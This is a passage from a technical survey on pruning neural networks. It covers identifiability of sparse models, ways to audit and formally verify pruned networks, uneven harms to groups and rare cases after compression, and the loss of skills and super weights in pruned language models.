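The true formula for entropy contains logarithms, which the researchers had excluded from the search. The program found

$$0.1071 + 2.4043\,x_1x_4 - 2.7208\,|x_2|^2 ,$$

which still reproduced about 98% of the variation in the network's output. A high score like this would not warn a physicist that the formula has the wrong form. Checking it against known cases would. The entropy of every pure state is exactly zero, but this formula gives 0.107 for the pure state with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 0.028 for a pure state with $x_1 = x_4 = |x_2| = \tfrac12$.

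The search also needed some knowledge of physics. Zhang and colleagues split the network's expression into one part for the probabilities and one for the interference terms before they shortened it. When they mixed the two kinds of variables, the short formula explained only 8% of the variation in purity and was less accurate than a constant for entropy.

### Several sparse models can fit the same data

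The two-weight network in the discussion of second-order pruning had correlated inputs, so pruning could keep either weight. The same problem arises in physical systems, where the laws of motion often make variables rise and fall together.

Suppose a mass on a heavily damped spring follows $a = -2x - 3v$, where $x$ is its position, $v$ its velocity and $a$ its acceleration. If an experimenter starts it at $x = 1$ with velocity −1, its position is $x = e^{-t}$, so $v = -x$ and $a = x$ throughout the recording. Any equation $a = c_1 x + c_2 v$ with $c_1 - c_2 = 1$ fits these data perfectly.

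| Model | Error on the recording | Acceleration when released from rest at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = -2x - 3v$ (true) | 0 | −2 |
| $a = x$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a = -v$ | 0 | 0 |

The two wrong models have one term each, so a method that looks for the sparsest accurate model would choose either of them over the true one. The spring would push the mass away from the middle if $a = x$, and there would be no spring if $a = -v$. Thresholding doesn't help either, because least squares has no unique solution here and standard software returns the one with the smallest coefficients, $0.5x - 0.5v$, which is also wrong.

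Real recordings seldom contain an exact relation like this, but approximate ones are common. If $x$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, $x^2$ differs from $2x - 1$ by at most 0.01. Li and colleagues warn that with high-degree polynomial terms, small measurement errors can change the regression's coefficients a lot. One remedy is to fit many models to random samples of the data and see which terms appear consistently. This can reveal an unstable choice of terms, but it cannot correct one when every sample comes from the same recording of the spring, because $v = -x$ holds in all of them.

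A second experiment can determine the coefficients. If the mass starts at $x = 1$ with velocity $-2$, it follows $x = e^{-2t}$, so $v = -2x$ and $a = 4x$. The coefficients must then satisfy both $c_1 - c_2 = 1$ and $c_1 - 2c_2 = 4$. The only solution is $c_1 = -2$ and $c_2 = -3$, which are the coefficients of the true law.

### Pruning parameters that the data do not determine

In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) turn this concern into a rule for designing and pruning networks. They use an ordinary neural network to supply some or all of the rates of change in a differential equation, then ask how precisely the data determine each weight.

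Let $G_{ij}$ be the change in measurement $i$ per unit change in parameter $\theta_j$, and let $W$ be a diagonal matrix that gives precise measurements more weight. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = G^\top W G .$$

Its inverse approximates the uncertainty of the estimates. The half-width of the confidence interval for parameter $q$, as a percentage of the parameter itself, is

$$\text{CI}_q = 100\% \cdot \frac{t\,\sqrt{[F^{-1}]_{qq}}}{|\theta_q|} ,$$

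where $t$ is about 2 for 95% confidence. For the first spring recording, the two columns of $G$ are $x$ and $-x$. $F$ then has no inverse, which alerts the researcher that the data cannot separate the two coefficients.

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto contrast their rule with pruning by saliency, but the two are closely related. If the loss is half the weighted squared error, $F$ is the same approximation to the Hessian that Hassibi and Stork used. The saliency in Optimal Brain Surgeon is then $S_q = \theta_q^2 / (2[F^{-1}]_{qq})$, and substituting this into the confidence interval gives

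$$\text{CI}_q = 100\% \cdot \frac{t}{\sqrt{2 S_q}} .$$

A wide relative interval therefore means a low saliency, and both measures rank the parameters in the same order. The statistical version adds a natural cutoff at 100%. Above that, the data are compatible with a value of zero, and the saliency is below about 2. It is safer to recalculate the intervals after each deletion, as with the unit rankings that Sharma and colleagues tested.

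The study's main example is an oscillator with cubic terms and damping. The conventional network came from earlier work, and both networks learned from the same noise-free recording:

| | Conventional network | Network selected by identifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 4 layers of 20 | 1 layer of 6 |
| Parameters | 1,362 | 32 |
| Error on the training recording | 7% and 8% | below 1% |
| Error from a new starting point | 12% and 14% | about 4% |

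The errors are relative to the range of the data, and the pairs refer to the two variables. The conventional network oscillated too fast from the new starting point. Its Fisher matrix had no inverse, so many settings of its weights would fit the recording about equally well.

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto obtained the 32-parameter network without pruning. They trained 20 small networks of increasing size and ranked them by accuracy, number of parameters and width of the confidence intervals. They trained the two networks in the table differently, using a global search for the small one and ordinary gradient descent for the large one. A network with 1,362 parameters should be able to fit a noise-free curve to better than 7%, so part of the difference probably comes from the training. The researchers note that networks of the same size gave different results under the two procedures.

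The researchers pruned a second model of the oscillator, in which the equation for one variable was known and a network with 33 parameters supplied the other. With data from one starting point, the widest confidence interval was 881%. Using two starting points, with the same total amount of data, reduced it to 278%. The researchers then removed parameters with absolute values below 0.1 and intervals above 100%, and refitted the rest. The widest interval fell to 84%, with no loss of accuracy. Some of this last improvement is automatic, because the rule deletes parameters with wide intervals.

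In a simulated epidemic, two networks fit the number of infected people well, but only one accurately estimated how the transmission rate changed over time. Both were trained only on infection numbers from the same two outbreaks. A conventional network with 34 parameters matched those numbers to within 1.1%, but its estimate of the transmission rate was off by 20%. The estimate from a network with eight parameters was off by 0.16%.

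Even with well-determined weights, the 32-parameter network is a combination of six curves, and a physicist would not recognise the cubic law in it without further work.

### Recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often model brain function with recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Such a network is itself a dynamical system. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* compares ways of pruning these networks without retraining them, on eight tasks that involve memory, timing and sequences.

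The study's preferred rule feeds noise into the network and watches how the units fluctuate. If units $i$ and $j$ fluctuate together, they probably share information by other routes, so the connection between them is more likely to be redundant. A positive connection of weight $w$ survives with probability

$$p = K\,w\,\text{Var}(x_i - x_j) ,$$

where $K$ sets the overall sparsity. If it survives, its weight becomes $w/p$, which compensates for the connections that disappear.

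Between 10% and 80% sparsity, networks pruned with the noise-based rule kept on average about 6 percentage points more of their original performance than networks pruned with a recurrent version of Optimal Brain Surgeon, and 17 points more than magnitude-pruned networks. At 80% sparsity, the noise-based rule still preserved a significant part of the performance, while the other methods were at or near chance.

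The study measures performance, not interpretability, and the noise-based rule is a poor choice for someone who wants to read the weights. A surviving weight equals $1/(K\,\text{Var}(x_i - x_j))$, so the original $w$ cancels out. For example, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 with survival probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5 both become 0.8. The pruned weight reflects how similarly two units fluctuate, but no longer how strongly they were connected. The rule also picks which connections to keep at random, so two runs produce different wiring diagrams.

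### Whether the system itself is sparse

All these methods work best if the true system is sparse, which researchers often assume. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, tested this assumption on eight simulated robot tasks where they could calculate the true dependencies. For every pair of variables, they took the derivative of one variable's value after a time step with respect to the other's value before it. A derivative that is zero in every recorded situation suggests that the second variable never directly affects the first.

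In four of the eight tasks, every derivative was nonzero at least once in the recordings. In the other four, the share of derivatives that were always zero was 5% for a running cheetah and a walker, 12% for a swimmer and 19% for a simple two-joint arm. These percentages are upper limits, since a derivative could become nonzero in a situation that the recordings missed. No derivative with respect to the robots' control signals was always zero.

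Pandaram and colleagues found sparsity that changes over time. In one task, where a robot finger turns an object, many variables influence one another while the finger touches the object, and fewer do while the object spins freely. A pruned network has the same connections at all times, so it has to keep those that matter only during contact. If contact is rare in the training data, a pruning method that averages the loss over all moments may delete these connections.

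The result is weaker evidence against SINDy than it seems, because a system can have few terms and still have few zero derivatives. The Lorenz equations use only 7 of 30 candidate terms, yet eight of the nine derivatives of $\dot x$, $\dot y$ and $\dot z$ with respect to $x$, $y$ and $z$ are nonzero. Over a time step even the ninth can become nonzero, since $z$ changes $y$ and $y$ changes $x$. The robot tasks are therefore strong evidence against deleting most of the connections between a model's inputs and outputs, but they don't rule out a short equation that involves nearly all the variables.

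## What an audit of a pruned model can establish

A pruned network is often still too large to write out as an equation. An auditor can read its structure, test how it responds to chosen inputs, or prove a limit on its output. Having few weights makes the reading and the proof easier but makes little difference to testing.

### Reading the structure

An auditor can prove that a pruned network's output does not depend on an input by showing that no chain of nonzero weights connects them. A lender might use this to show that its model ignores an applicant's sex. This is rarely possible in a dense network, where nearly every input is connected to every output. Even in a pruned network, though, sex could still affect the output indirectly, through inputs correlated with it. In the earlier two-weight example, the pruned unit $1.25\,x_2$ has no connection to $x_1$, but part of its weight on $x_2$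 replaces the effect of $x_1$, because the two inputs are correlated.

Pruning sometimes removes all of a unit's incoming weights, so the unit always outputs the same number. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, delete such units without changing what the network computes. If a unit always outputs 0.5 and its connection to a later unit has weight 2, they add 1 to the later unit's constant and delete the first unit, so an auditor has one fewer unit to explain.

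The wiring does not tell an auditor what the remaining units stand for. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, describe what one would want to find in a world model, a network that predicts what a robot or vehicle will observe next. Such a model turns an observation into a hidden state $z$, moves $z$ one step forward in time, and turns the result back into an observation. They call it physically interpretable if some translation $v$ turns hidden states into physical variables, such as position and velocity, and

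$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z)) .$$

Here $\text{dyn}$ is the model's step and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the true physical step. An auditor should get the same answer by translating the hidden state and then applying the laws of physics as by letting the model take its step and then translating the result.

Their four principles are ways to build models closer to this ideal:

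- Give separate functions separate parts of the hidden state.
- Make the hidden state change when something relevant changes, such as an object's position, but not when the lighting does.
- Train on whatever physical information is available, even if it is only a rough range.
- Generate different parts of the predicted image with separate small networks, which should be easier to verify.

In two simple simulations, the first three principles mostly improved predictions of the physical state. Applying the fourth to a simulated lunar lander, by splitting the image generator into three, cut the generator's parameters by 78% but raised its average squared error from 0.19 to 0.31. The researchers measured size and accuracy but did not report formally verifying the smaller generators.

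None of the principles involves pruning. Pruning could remove most of a world model's weights and still leave each physical variable spread over many hidden units. An auditor would then have fewer connections to read but no labels for the units they connect.

### Testing responses to actions

A planner uses a world model to ask what would happen if the robot acted differently. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose to audit this ability directly. They run a simulator twice from the same state, once with the planned actions and once with a small change $\delta$ to the first action. The difference between the two outcomes is the true effect $\Delta$, and the difference between the model's two predictions is $\hat\Delta$. The Action Perturbation score is

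$$\text{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} ,$$

averaged so that larger true effects count for more. A perfect model scores 0. A model that ignores the change scores 1, so anything above 1 is worse than ignoring it.

This kind of test can detect wrong models of the damped spring from the discussion of physical systems. The true law was $a = -2x - 3v$, but $a = x$ and $a = -v$ also fitted the recording exactly. If we raise the position by 0.1 and keep the velocity fixed, the true acceleration changes by −0.2. The model $a = x$ predicts a change of +0.1, for a score of $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$, and $a = -v$ predicts no change, for a score of 1. Both wrong models therefore fail the test.

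Gaggar and colleagues took a published world model for robots and retrained only the part that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions from one of three sources. They then tested it on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. The table gives the results five steps after a change of size 0.2.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
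|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with random noise added | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

The lowest scores that could be expected were 0.37 for pushing and 0.19 for the peg task, because translating hidden states into positions adds errors. The model trained only on demonstrations did worse on the peg task than it would have by ignoring the change, probably because it had rarely seen actions that differed from the expert's.

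The results also depend on how far ahead the model predicts. When predicting one step ahead on the push task, the model trained with noise scored 1.31 and the model trained on plain demonstrations scored 0.76, the reverse of their order in the table. All three models scored above 1 when predicting ten steps ahead on the peg task. An auditor therefore has to choose a prediction horizon that matches how the robot will plan.

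Gaggar and colleagues did not study sparsity or prune any models. Their measure needs only a model's predictions, so it works equally well on a dense network, but it could be useful for comparing a pruned world model with its original. The test currently requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which excludes real robots. In this comparison, the original network could replace the simulator, because an auditor can restart a network from any state. The comparison would show whether pruning had changed the predicted effects of actions, but not whether either network's predictions were correct.

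### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

A test covers only the cases someone tries, whereas a proof has to cover every input in a range. Exact proofs are possible for networks of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, p)$, because each unit either passes on its sum $p$ or outputs zero. Take two such units with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1:

$$p_A = x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 + 1.1, \qquad p_B = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \max(0, p_A) - \max(0, p_B) .$$

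The auditor wants to know how large $y$ can get. Adding up the extremes puts $p_A$ between −0.2 and 2.4, and $p_B$ between −2 and 2. Both units are undecided, since each is on for some inputs and off for others.

To hand the problem to a solver, we give each undecided unit a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $p$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the unit's output $h$ has to satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge p, \qquad h \le U\delta, \qquad h \le p - L(1-\delta) .$$

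The second and fourth conditions force $h = p$ when $\delta = 1$, and the first and third force $h = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. Everything except the switches is now linear, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

Two switches have four possible settings, and each additional undecided unit doubles that number, so 30 undecided units have more than a billion. Pruning can remove switches. If we delete the weight 0.3, $p_A$ lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so unit A is always on and needs no switch, which leaves only two settings. The largest possible $y$ falls from 2.4 to 2.1, and it occurs at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ in both networks.

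A solver seldom has to try every setting. It first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. If that maximum is below the limit the auditor wants to prove, the solver can skip all the settings the easier problem covers. This works best when $L$ and $U$ are close together. For example, a unit should output 0 at $p = 0$. The easier problem allows an output of up to 1 when the bounds are −2 and 2, but only up to 0.5 when they are −1 and 1.

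Pruning brings the bounds closer together. The simplest way to calculate them gives a gap of

$$U - L = \sum_k |w_k| \cdot (\text{range of input } k) ,$$

so deleting a weight can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that this holds through all later layers as long as the other weights stay fixed. The proof does not cover retraining, or methods such as Optimal Brain Surgeon that adjust the surviving weights. In the networks they tested, the bounds still tightened after finetuning. The effect was largest in deep networks, because every layer can widen the bounds again. In the largest network with 20 layers, the average gap before pruning was about $10^{10}$.

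### How much pruning speeds up a proof

Lastruccio and colleagues trained 1,040 networks, most of them pruned, with 10,000 to 200,000 parameters before pruning. Some networks approximated a mathematical test function with several low points, and others approximated a chemical process that produces hydrogen-rich gas. The researchers used two solvers to find the input that gives each network's best output. This is the same calculation as proving a limit on the output, since the true maximum is the tightest limit.

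Pruning made the search between 10 and 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains for the largest networks. The search was still unfinished after two hours on many of the larger dense networks. It took seconds or less on sufficiently pruned versions of the chemical model.

Removing units helped the solver more than removing the same share of weights, because the switches belong to units. Deleting 80% of the weights eliminated only 13% to 32% of the switches, while deleting 60% of the units eliminated about 60%. For the largest networks on the test function, the solver could finish only after pruning removed 99% of the weights or 80% of the units. Removing 60% of the units was enough if the network had been trained with a penalty that pushes whole units towards zero. But removing whole units is also the kind of pruning most likely to make one unit represent several concepts, which makes the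 network harder to interpret.

The loss of accuracy ranged from negligible to severe. On the test function, the dense networks had average errors of 0.3% to 1.9%. Removing 99% of the weights raised the error of a small, deep network by up to 70 percentage points, but the error rose much less in the largest networks. In the chemical model, most pruned networks that solved quickly had errors below 1%. Single-weight pruning usually gave the best balance of speed and accuracy there. Pruning and retraining also take time, so someone who needs only one answer can sometimes get it faster with mild pruning or none.

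Earlier work on verification found a similar pattern. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), exact tools mostly failed to verify fully connected networks with 896 units and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes. After whole units were removed, some tools could verify every network in the study. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes pruning as an increasingly important way to prepare a network for such calculations. But the networks are still small. The image classifier VGG-16 has more than 600 times as many parameters as the largest network that Lastruccio and colleagues tried.

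### Why the original network may still fail

Suppose the safe limit in the two-unit example is 2.2. A proof that the pruned network never exceeds 2.1 correctly shows that it stays within the limit, but the original network reaches 2.4. The proof doesn't cover the original, which may be the network the auditor wanted to know about.

Two networks with similar accuracy can make different errors. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (*What do compressed deep neural networks forget?*, 2019) and Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (*Characterising bias in compressed models*, 2020) found that overall accuracy can hold up after pruning while accuracy falls on rare cases and for some groups of people. For example, if a group makes up 2% of the data and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, this adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

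The saliency formula helps explain why pruning can harm performance on some inputs more than others. Suppose an input equals 1 in 1% of the examples and 0 in the rest. In a single linear unit, a weight's saliency is proportional to the average squared input, which is 0.01 here. An equal weight on an input that is always 1 has 100 times the saliency. Pruning therefore tends to delete the weight for the rare input first, even if it is essential whenever that input appears. Pruning also damaged Zhang's vision transformer unevenly, affecting images of American alligators most.

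Later studies have found that the effect varies. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a paper on speech models, reviews work in which moderate pruning did not necessarily increase bias but high sparsity increased it for some groups. It also reviews one study in which a form of pruning reduced bias. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) shows that even a bias measure can hide changes when it averages over groups. After 15% pruning with a method called ShortGPT, a language model's preference for stereotypes rose by about 7 percentage points for men and fell by about 9 for women. These shifts largely cancelled out in the overall score.

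A pruning method can take such differences into account. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term based on the differences between paired inputs to SparseGPT's target, which changes which weights the method deletes and how it adjusts the rest. In nine language models, this improved results on two sets of questions about social bias without reducing general performance. Someone has to choose the pairs in advance, so the method offers less protection against damage that nobody expected.

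### Deploying the pruned network

If an engineer deploys the pruned network itself, the audit applies to the system in use. The audit can then look for uneven damage from pruning as a defect in that system, instead of leaving it as an unknown difference between the pruned network and the original.

The drawback of this approach is the accuracy lost to pruning. The chemical model lost little, but Zhang's vision transformer lost 22 percentage points when 90% of its weights were removed. The engineer also has to repeat any tests that the original passed, with separate results for each group that matters. Any further finetuning changes the weights again, so the audit has to come after it. This approach does not help an outside auditor who has to check a dense network already in use.

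### Bounding the difference

An auditor who needs a result about the original network can try to prove that its output never differs from the pruned network's by more than some amount $\tau$. In the two-unit example, deleting $0.3\,x_2$ changes $p_A$ by at most 0.3, and the step $\max(0, p)$ cannot enlarge the change. The pruned network's output is at most 2.1, so the original's is at most $2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4$. This proves that the original stays within a limit of 2.5, but doesn't establish whether it stays within 2.2.

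*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for classifiers. If pruning changes each output by at most $\tau$, it changes one class's lead over another by at most $2\tau$. So if the pruned network's top class leads every other class by more than $2\tau$ throughout a range of inputs, the original network gives the same answer there.

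The difficulty is finding a small enough $\tau$. A quick method goes through the layers and assumes the worst each time. The existing difference can grow by a factor of up to $\alpha$, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in the pruned layer, and each layer adds some new difference. With ten layers, $\alpha = 3$ and a new difference of 0.01 per layer, the bound is

$$0.01 \times (1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^9) \approx 295 ,$$

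which is too large to be of any use for most networks.

Differential verification gets tighter bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs by analyzing both networks together. If we bound the two-unit networks separately by adding up extremes, the original's output lies between −2 and 2.4 and the pruned one's between −1.9 and 2.1, so they could differ by as much as 4.3. If we bound the difference directly, the limit is 0.3, because everything the two networks share cancels. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a tool that does this and returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" when it runs out of time or memory. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds further.

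Teuber, Kern and colleagues improved on these tools with a program called VeryDiff (*Revisiting Differential Verification*, 2024). On pruned networks for recognising handwritten digits, it proved a bound on the difference in numerical outputs in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best competing tool in the same test. Such a bound does not guarantee that the networks choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues show that proving identical classifications is in general as hard as verifying a single network, and they consider it typically impossible over large ranges of inputs because pruning always changes some answers.

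They therefore ask only that the pruned network agree wherever the original's confidence is at least $\delta$. Confidence of $\delta$ means that the original's chosen class leads every other by at least

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right) ,$$

which is about 2.2 for 90% confidence. If pruning can change the lead by less than that, the two networks agree on all such inputs. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved this weaker kind of agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool.

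The weaker guarantee leaves out every input on which the original is unsure, and these may well include rare cases. Tracking the difference also means analysing the large original as well as the pruned copy, which loses some of the speed that pruning was meant to provide. Even when $\tau$ is very small, only claims about outputs carry over to the original. An explanation read from the pruned network may still be wrong about the original, as it was for $1.25\,x_2$.

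In some cases pruning does not change a network's behavior. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a method that divides the inputs into slices and looks for neurons whose removal provably leaves the network equivalent within a slice. The auditor then has a smaller network that is exactly equivalent to the original on each slice, but may have many such networks to check.

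### Using the pruned network to find failures

A pruned network can also help an auditor find failures in the original, even without a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) use a solver to search the pruned network for suspicious inputs, then run each one through the original. In the two-unit example, the solver would find $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The pruned network outputs 2.1 there, which is within the 2.2 limit, but the original outputs 2.4, which violates it.

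The tests covered 160 problems, each a search for a slightly altered image that would change the answer of a small classifier of digits or clothing. With 90% of the weights removed and no finetuning, the indirect search through the pruned network was faster than searching the original in 92.5% of cases. It worked even when the pruned network's own accuracy was close to guessing. Finetuning raised the figure to 96.3%, but when the time spent finetuning was included, searching the original directly was generally faster.

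Every failure found this way is a failure of the original network, because the program checks each one on that network. If the search finds nothing, the original may still have failures that the pruned network does not share.

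## What pruning removes from large language models

Researchers who prune a language model usually check the result with perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

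Early results were mostly encouraging. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), SparseGPT removed 50% to 60% of the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters and barely raised their perplexity, and Wanda performed about as well. But in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Wanda raised the perplexity of the Falcon 7B model from 19.93 to 85.68.

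*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives results at higher sparsities. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning without retraining. The dense model's perplexity is 5.47.

| Weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 |
| 70% | 77.08 | 27.77 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 |

The second-order method has almost no advantage at 50% sparsity, but a large one at 70% and above. By 80%, both models predict text very badly.

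### Lost skills that perplexity can miss

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it hardly changes when pruning damages the model's predictions for only a few of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and pruning lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.001, so the model can no longer calculate. The average loss rises by $\ln(900)/1000 = 0.0068$, which raises perplexity only from 8.37 to 8.43.

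*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that may show pruning harming a model's reasoning with little change in its perplexity. When the pruning method Wanda removed 20% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of 10%, perplexity rose from 8.37 to 8.70, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.7% to 43.9%. The paper's own method, which uses reasoning tasks to choose which weights to remove, had a worse perplexity of 9.57 at 20% sparsity but an accuracy of 70.8%.

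This evidence is weak because each score comes from only 128 questions, and on another benchmark the same increase in sparsity raised Wanda's accuracy from 59.5% to 72.1%. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also found no harm at 20% sparsity. There, GPT-4o graded a model's reasoning on competition maths problems and gave the Wanda-pruned version slightly higher marks than the original (2.63 compared with 2.50, and 2.30 compared with 2.23 when the models could write more). A model can lose a skill without its perplexity showing it, but light pruning doesn't reliably cause such a loss.

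### Reasoning models that fail to stop

A pruned model may score low on a skill it still has. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned models that write out a long chain of reasoning, mark its end and then give an answer. The table shows how a 7-billion-weight model pruned with SparseGPT did on maths problems that the dense model had solved.

| Outcome | 50% pruned | 60% pruned |
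|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Never finishes | 3.8% | 16.8% |
| Finishes with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |

Attempts that never finish account for 13 of the 13.9 points lost between the two sparsities. Allowing four times as much text hardly improved accuracy on a harder set of problems.

At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts had already stated the correct answer, typically after about an eighth of the text. The models then kept writing, often repeating themselves. A paragraph that repeated earlier text led to another repetitive one 3% of the time in the dense model and 33% of the time at 60% sparsity.

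The pruned model could still identify a good place to stop. Given the dense model's reasoning, it assigned the end marker a probability of more than 90% at the point where the dense model had stopped. At 70% sparsity, this probability fell to about 4%, so heavier pruning also damages the stopping signal.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared the activations of continuations that stopped with those of continuations that looped. They added the average difference to the pruned model's activations as it generated text. This improved both stopping and accuracy without changing any weights, so some of the reasoning ability must have survived pruning. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the deleted weights did the maths. But the correct answer had not appeared in 59% of the unfinished attempts, so failure to stop explains only part of the damage.

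### Single weights on which the whole model depends

Some weights matter far more than their size suggests. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept this weight and deleted 7,000 other unusually large ones, including some larger than it, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

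Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input and adds the result to one channel of this total. Without it, the model gives too much probability to common function words. For example, after "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

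Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found the resulting large values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In short texts, at most four of LLaMA2-7B's roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were extreme. The largest was above 2,000, while a typical activation was about 0.2. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations.

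Sun, Chen and colleagues changed only these few activations, at the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Like node D in the earlier four-node example, they are constants. The model needs them, but mean ablation would make them seem dispensable. Deleting the weights that produce them could destroy the model.

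The values stay nearly constant in their effect because of normalisation, which rescales the running total $h$ before each layer reads it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of channels, 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Suppose a token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two massive channels and about 0.2 elsewhere. After rescaling, these become about 55, −32 and 0.004. The token's own content almost disappears, so later layers receive nearly the same input from it in every text.

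Attention, the step in which tokens take information from one another, then concentrates on these tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports that this concentration vanished when the researchers removed the massive activations from LLaMA3 8B. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations to where current designs place normalisation, and suppressed them without making the models worse at predicting text.

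Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, replicated the main result in five models, using the super-weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they deleted the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect, so size alone is not enough to identify a super weight. In OLMo-7B, deleting the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing among four answers is much easier than writing text, so a multiple-choice test can miss severe damage that perplexity reveals.

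Researchers also trained small sets of weights while keeping all the others fixed. Training only the largest weights, which they had selected as super weights, reduced the OLMo models' accuracy to the level of guessing. In OLMo-1B, training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved accuracy from about 61% to 64%. So a weight can be essential to a model without being a good one to train when adjusting a skill. Something similar may hold for larger parts of a model, since *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of pivotal subnetworks in models made up of many specialised ones.

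It is risky to call a weight unimportant because it is smaller than others or because its effect appears on only a few tokens. But super weights probably do not explain why pruned models fail at 70% sparsity. Magnitude pruning should keep a super weight because it is unusually large, even if it is not the largest. Wanda should keep it too, because its input is also large.

### An attempt to prune a model down to one skill

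If each skill had its own units, we could prune a general model down to a small one that does a single job, then study the small one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this idea in *On the creation of narrow AI* with compositional multitask sparse parity, an artificial task with nested skills.

The input is a string of zeros and ones, with a few control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit selects its own fixed group of task bits, and the network has to determine whether that group contains an odd number of ones. If several control bits are on, the network has to count the ones across all their groups.

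For example, suppose three control bits select the groups 101, 110 and 010. The first two groups each contain two 1s and the third contains one, so the separate answers are even, even and odd. With all three control bits on, the total is five, which is odd. A network that has learned the separate skills can combine their answers, because a total is odd exactly when an odd number of its parts are odd.

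A narrow skill that combines simpler ones can be hard to learn by itself. In one experiment, the combined skill covered 16 task bits in four groups. None of 40 networks learned it from two billion examples of the combined skill alone. When the training data also included the four separate skills, 27 of 40 networks learned it. Someone who wants a network with only the combined skill may therefore have to train a broader network first and then remove the other skills.

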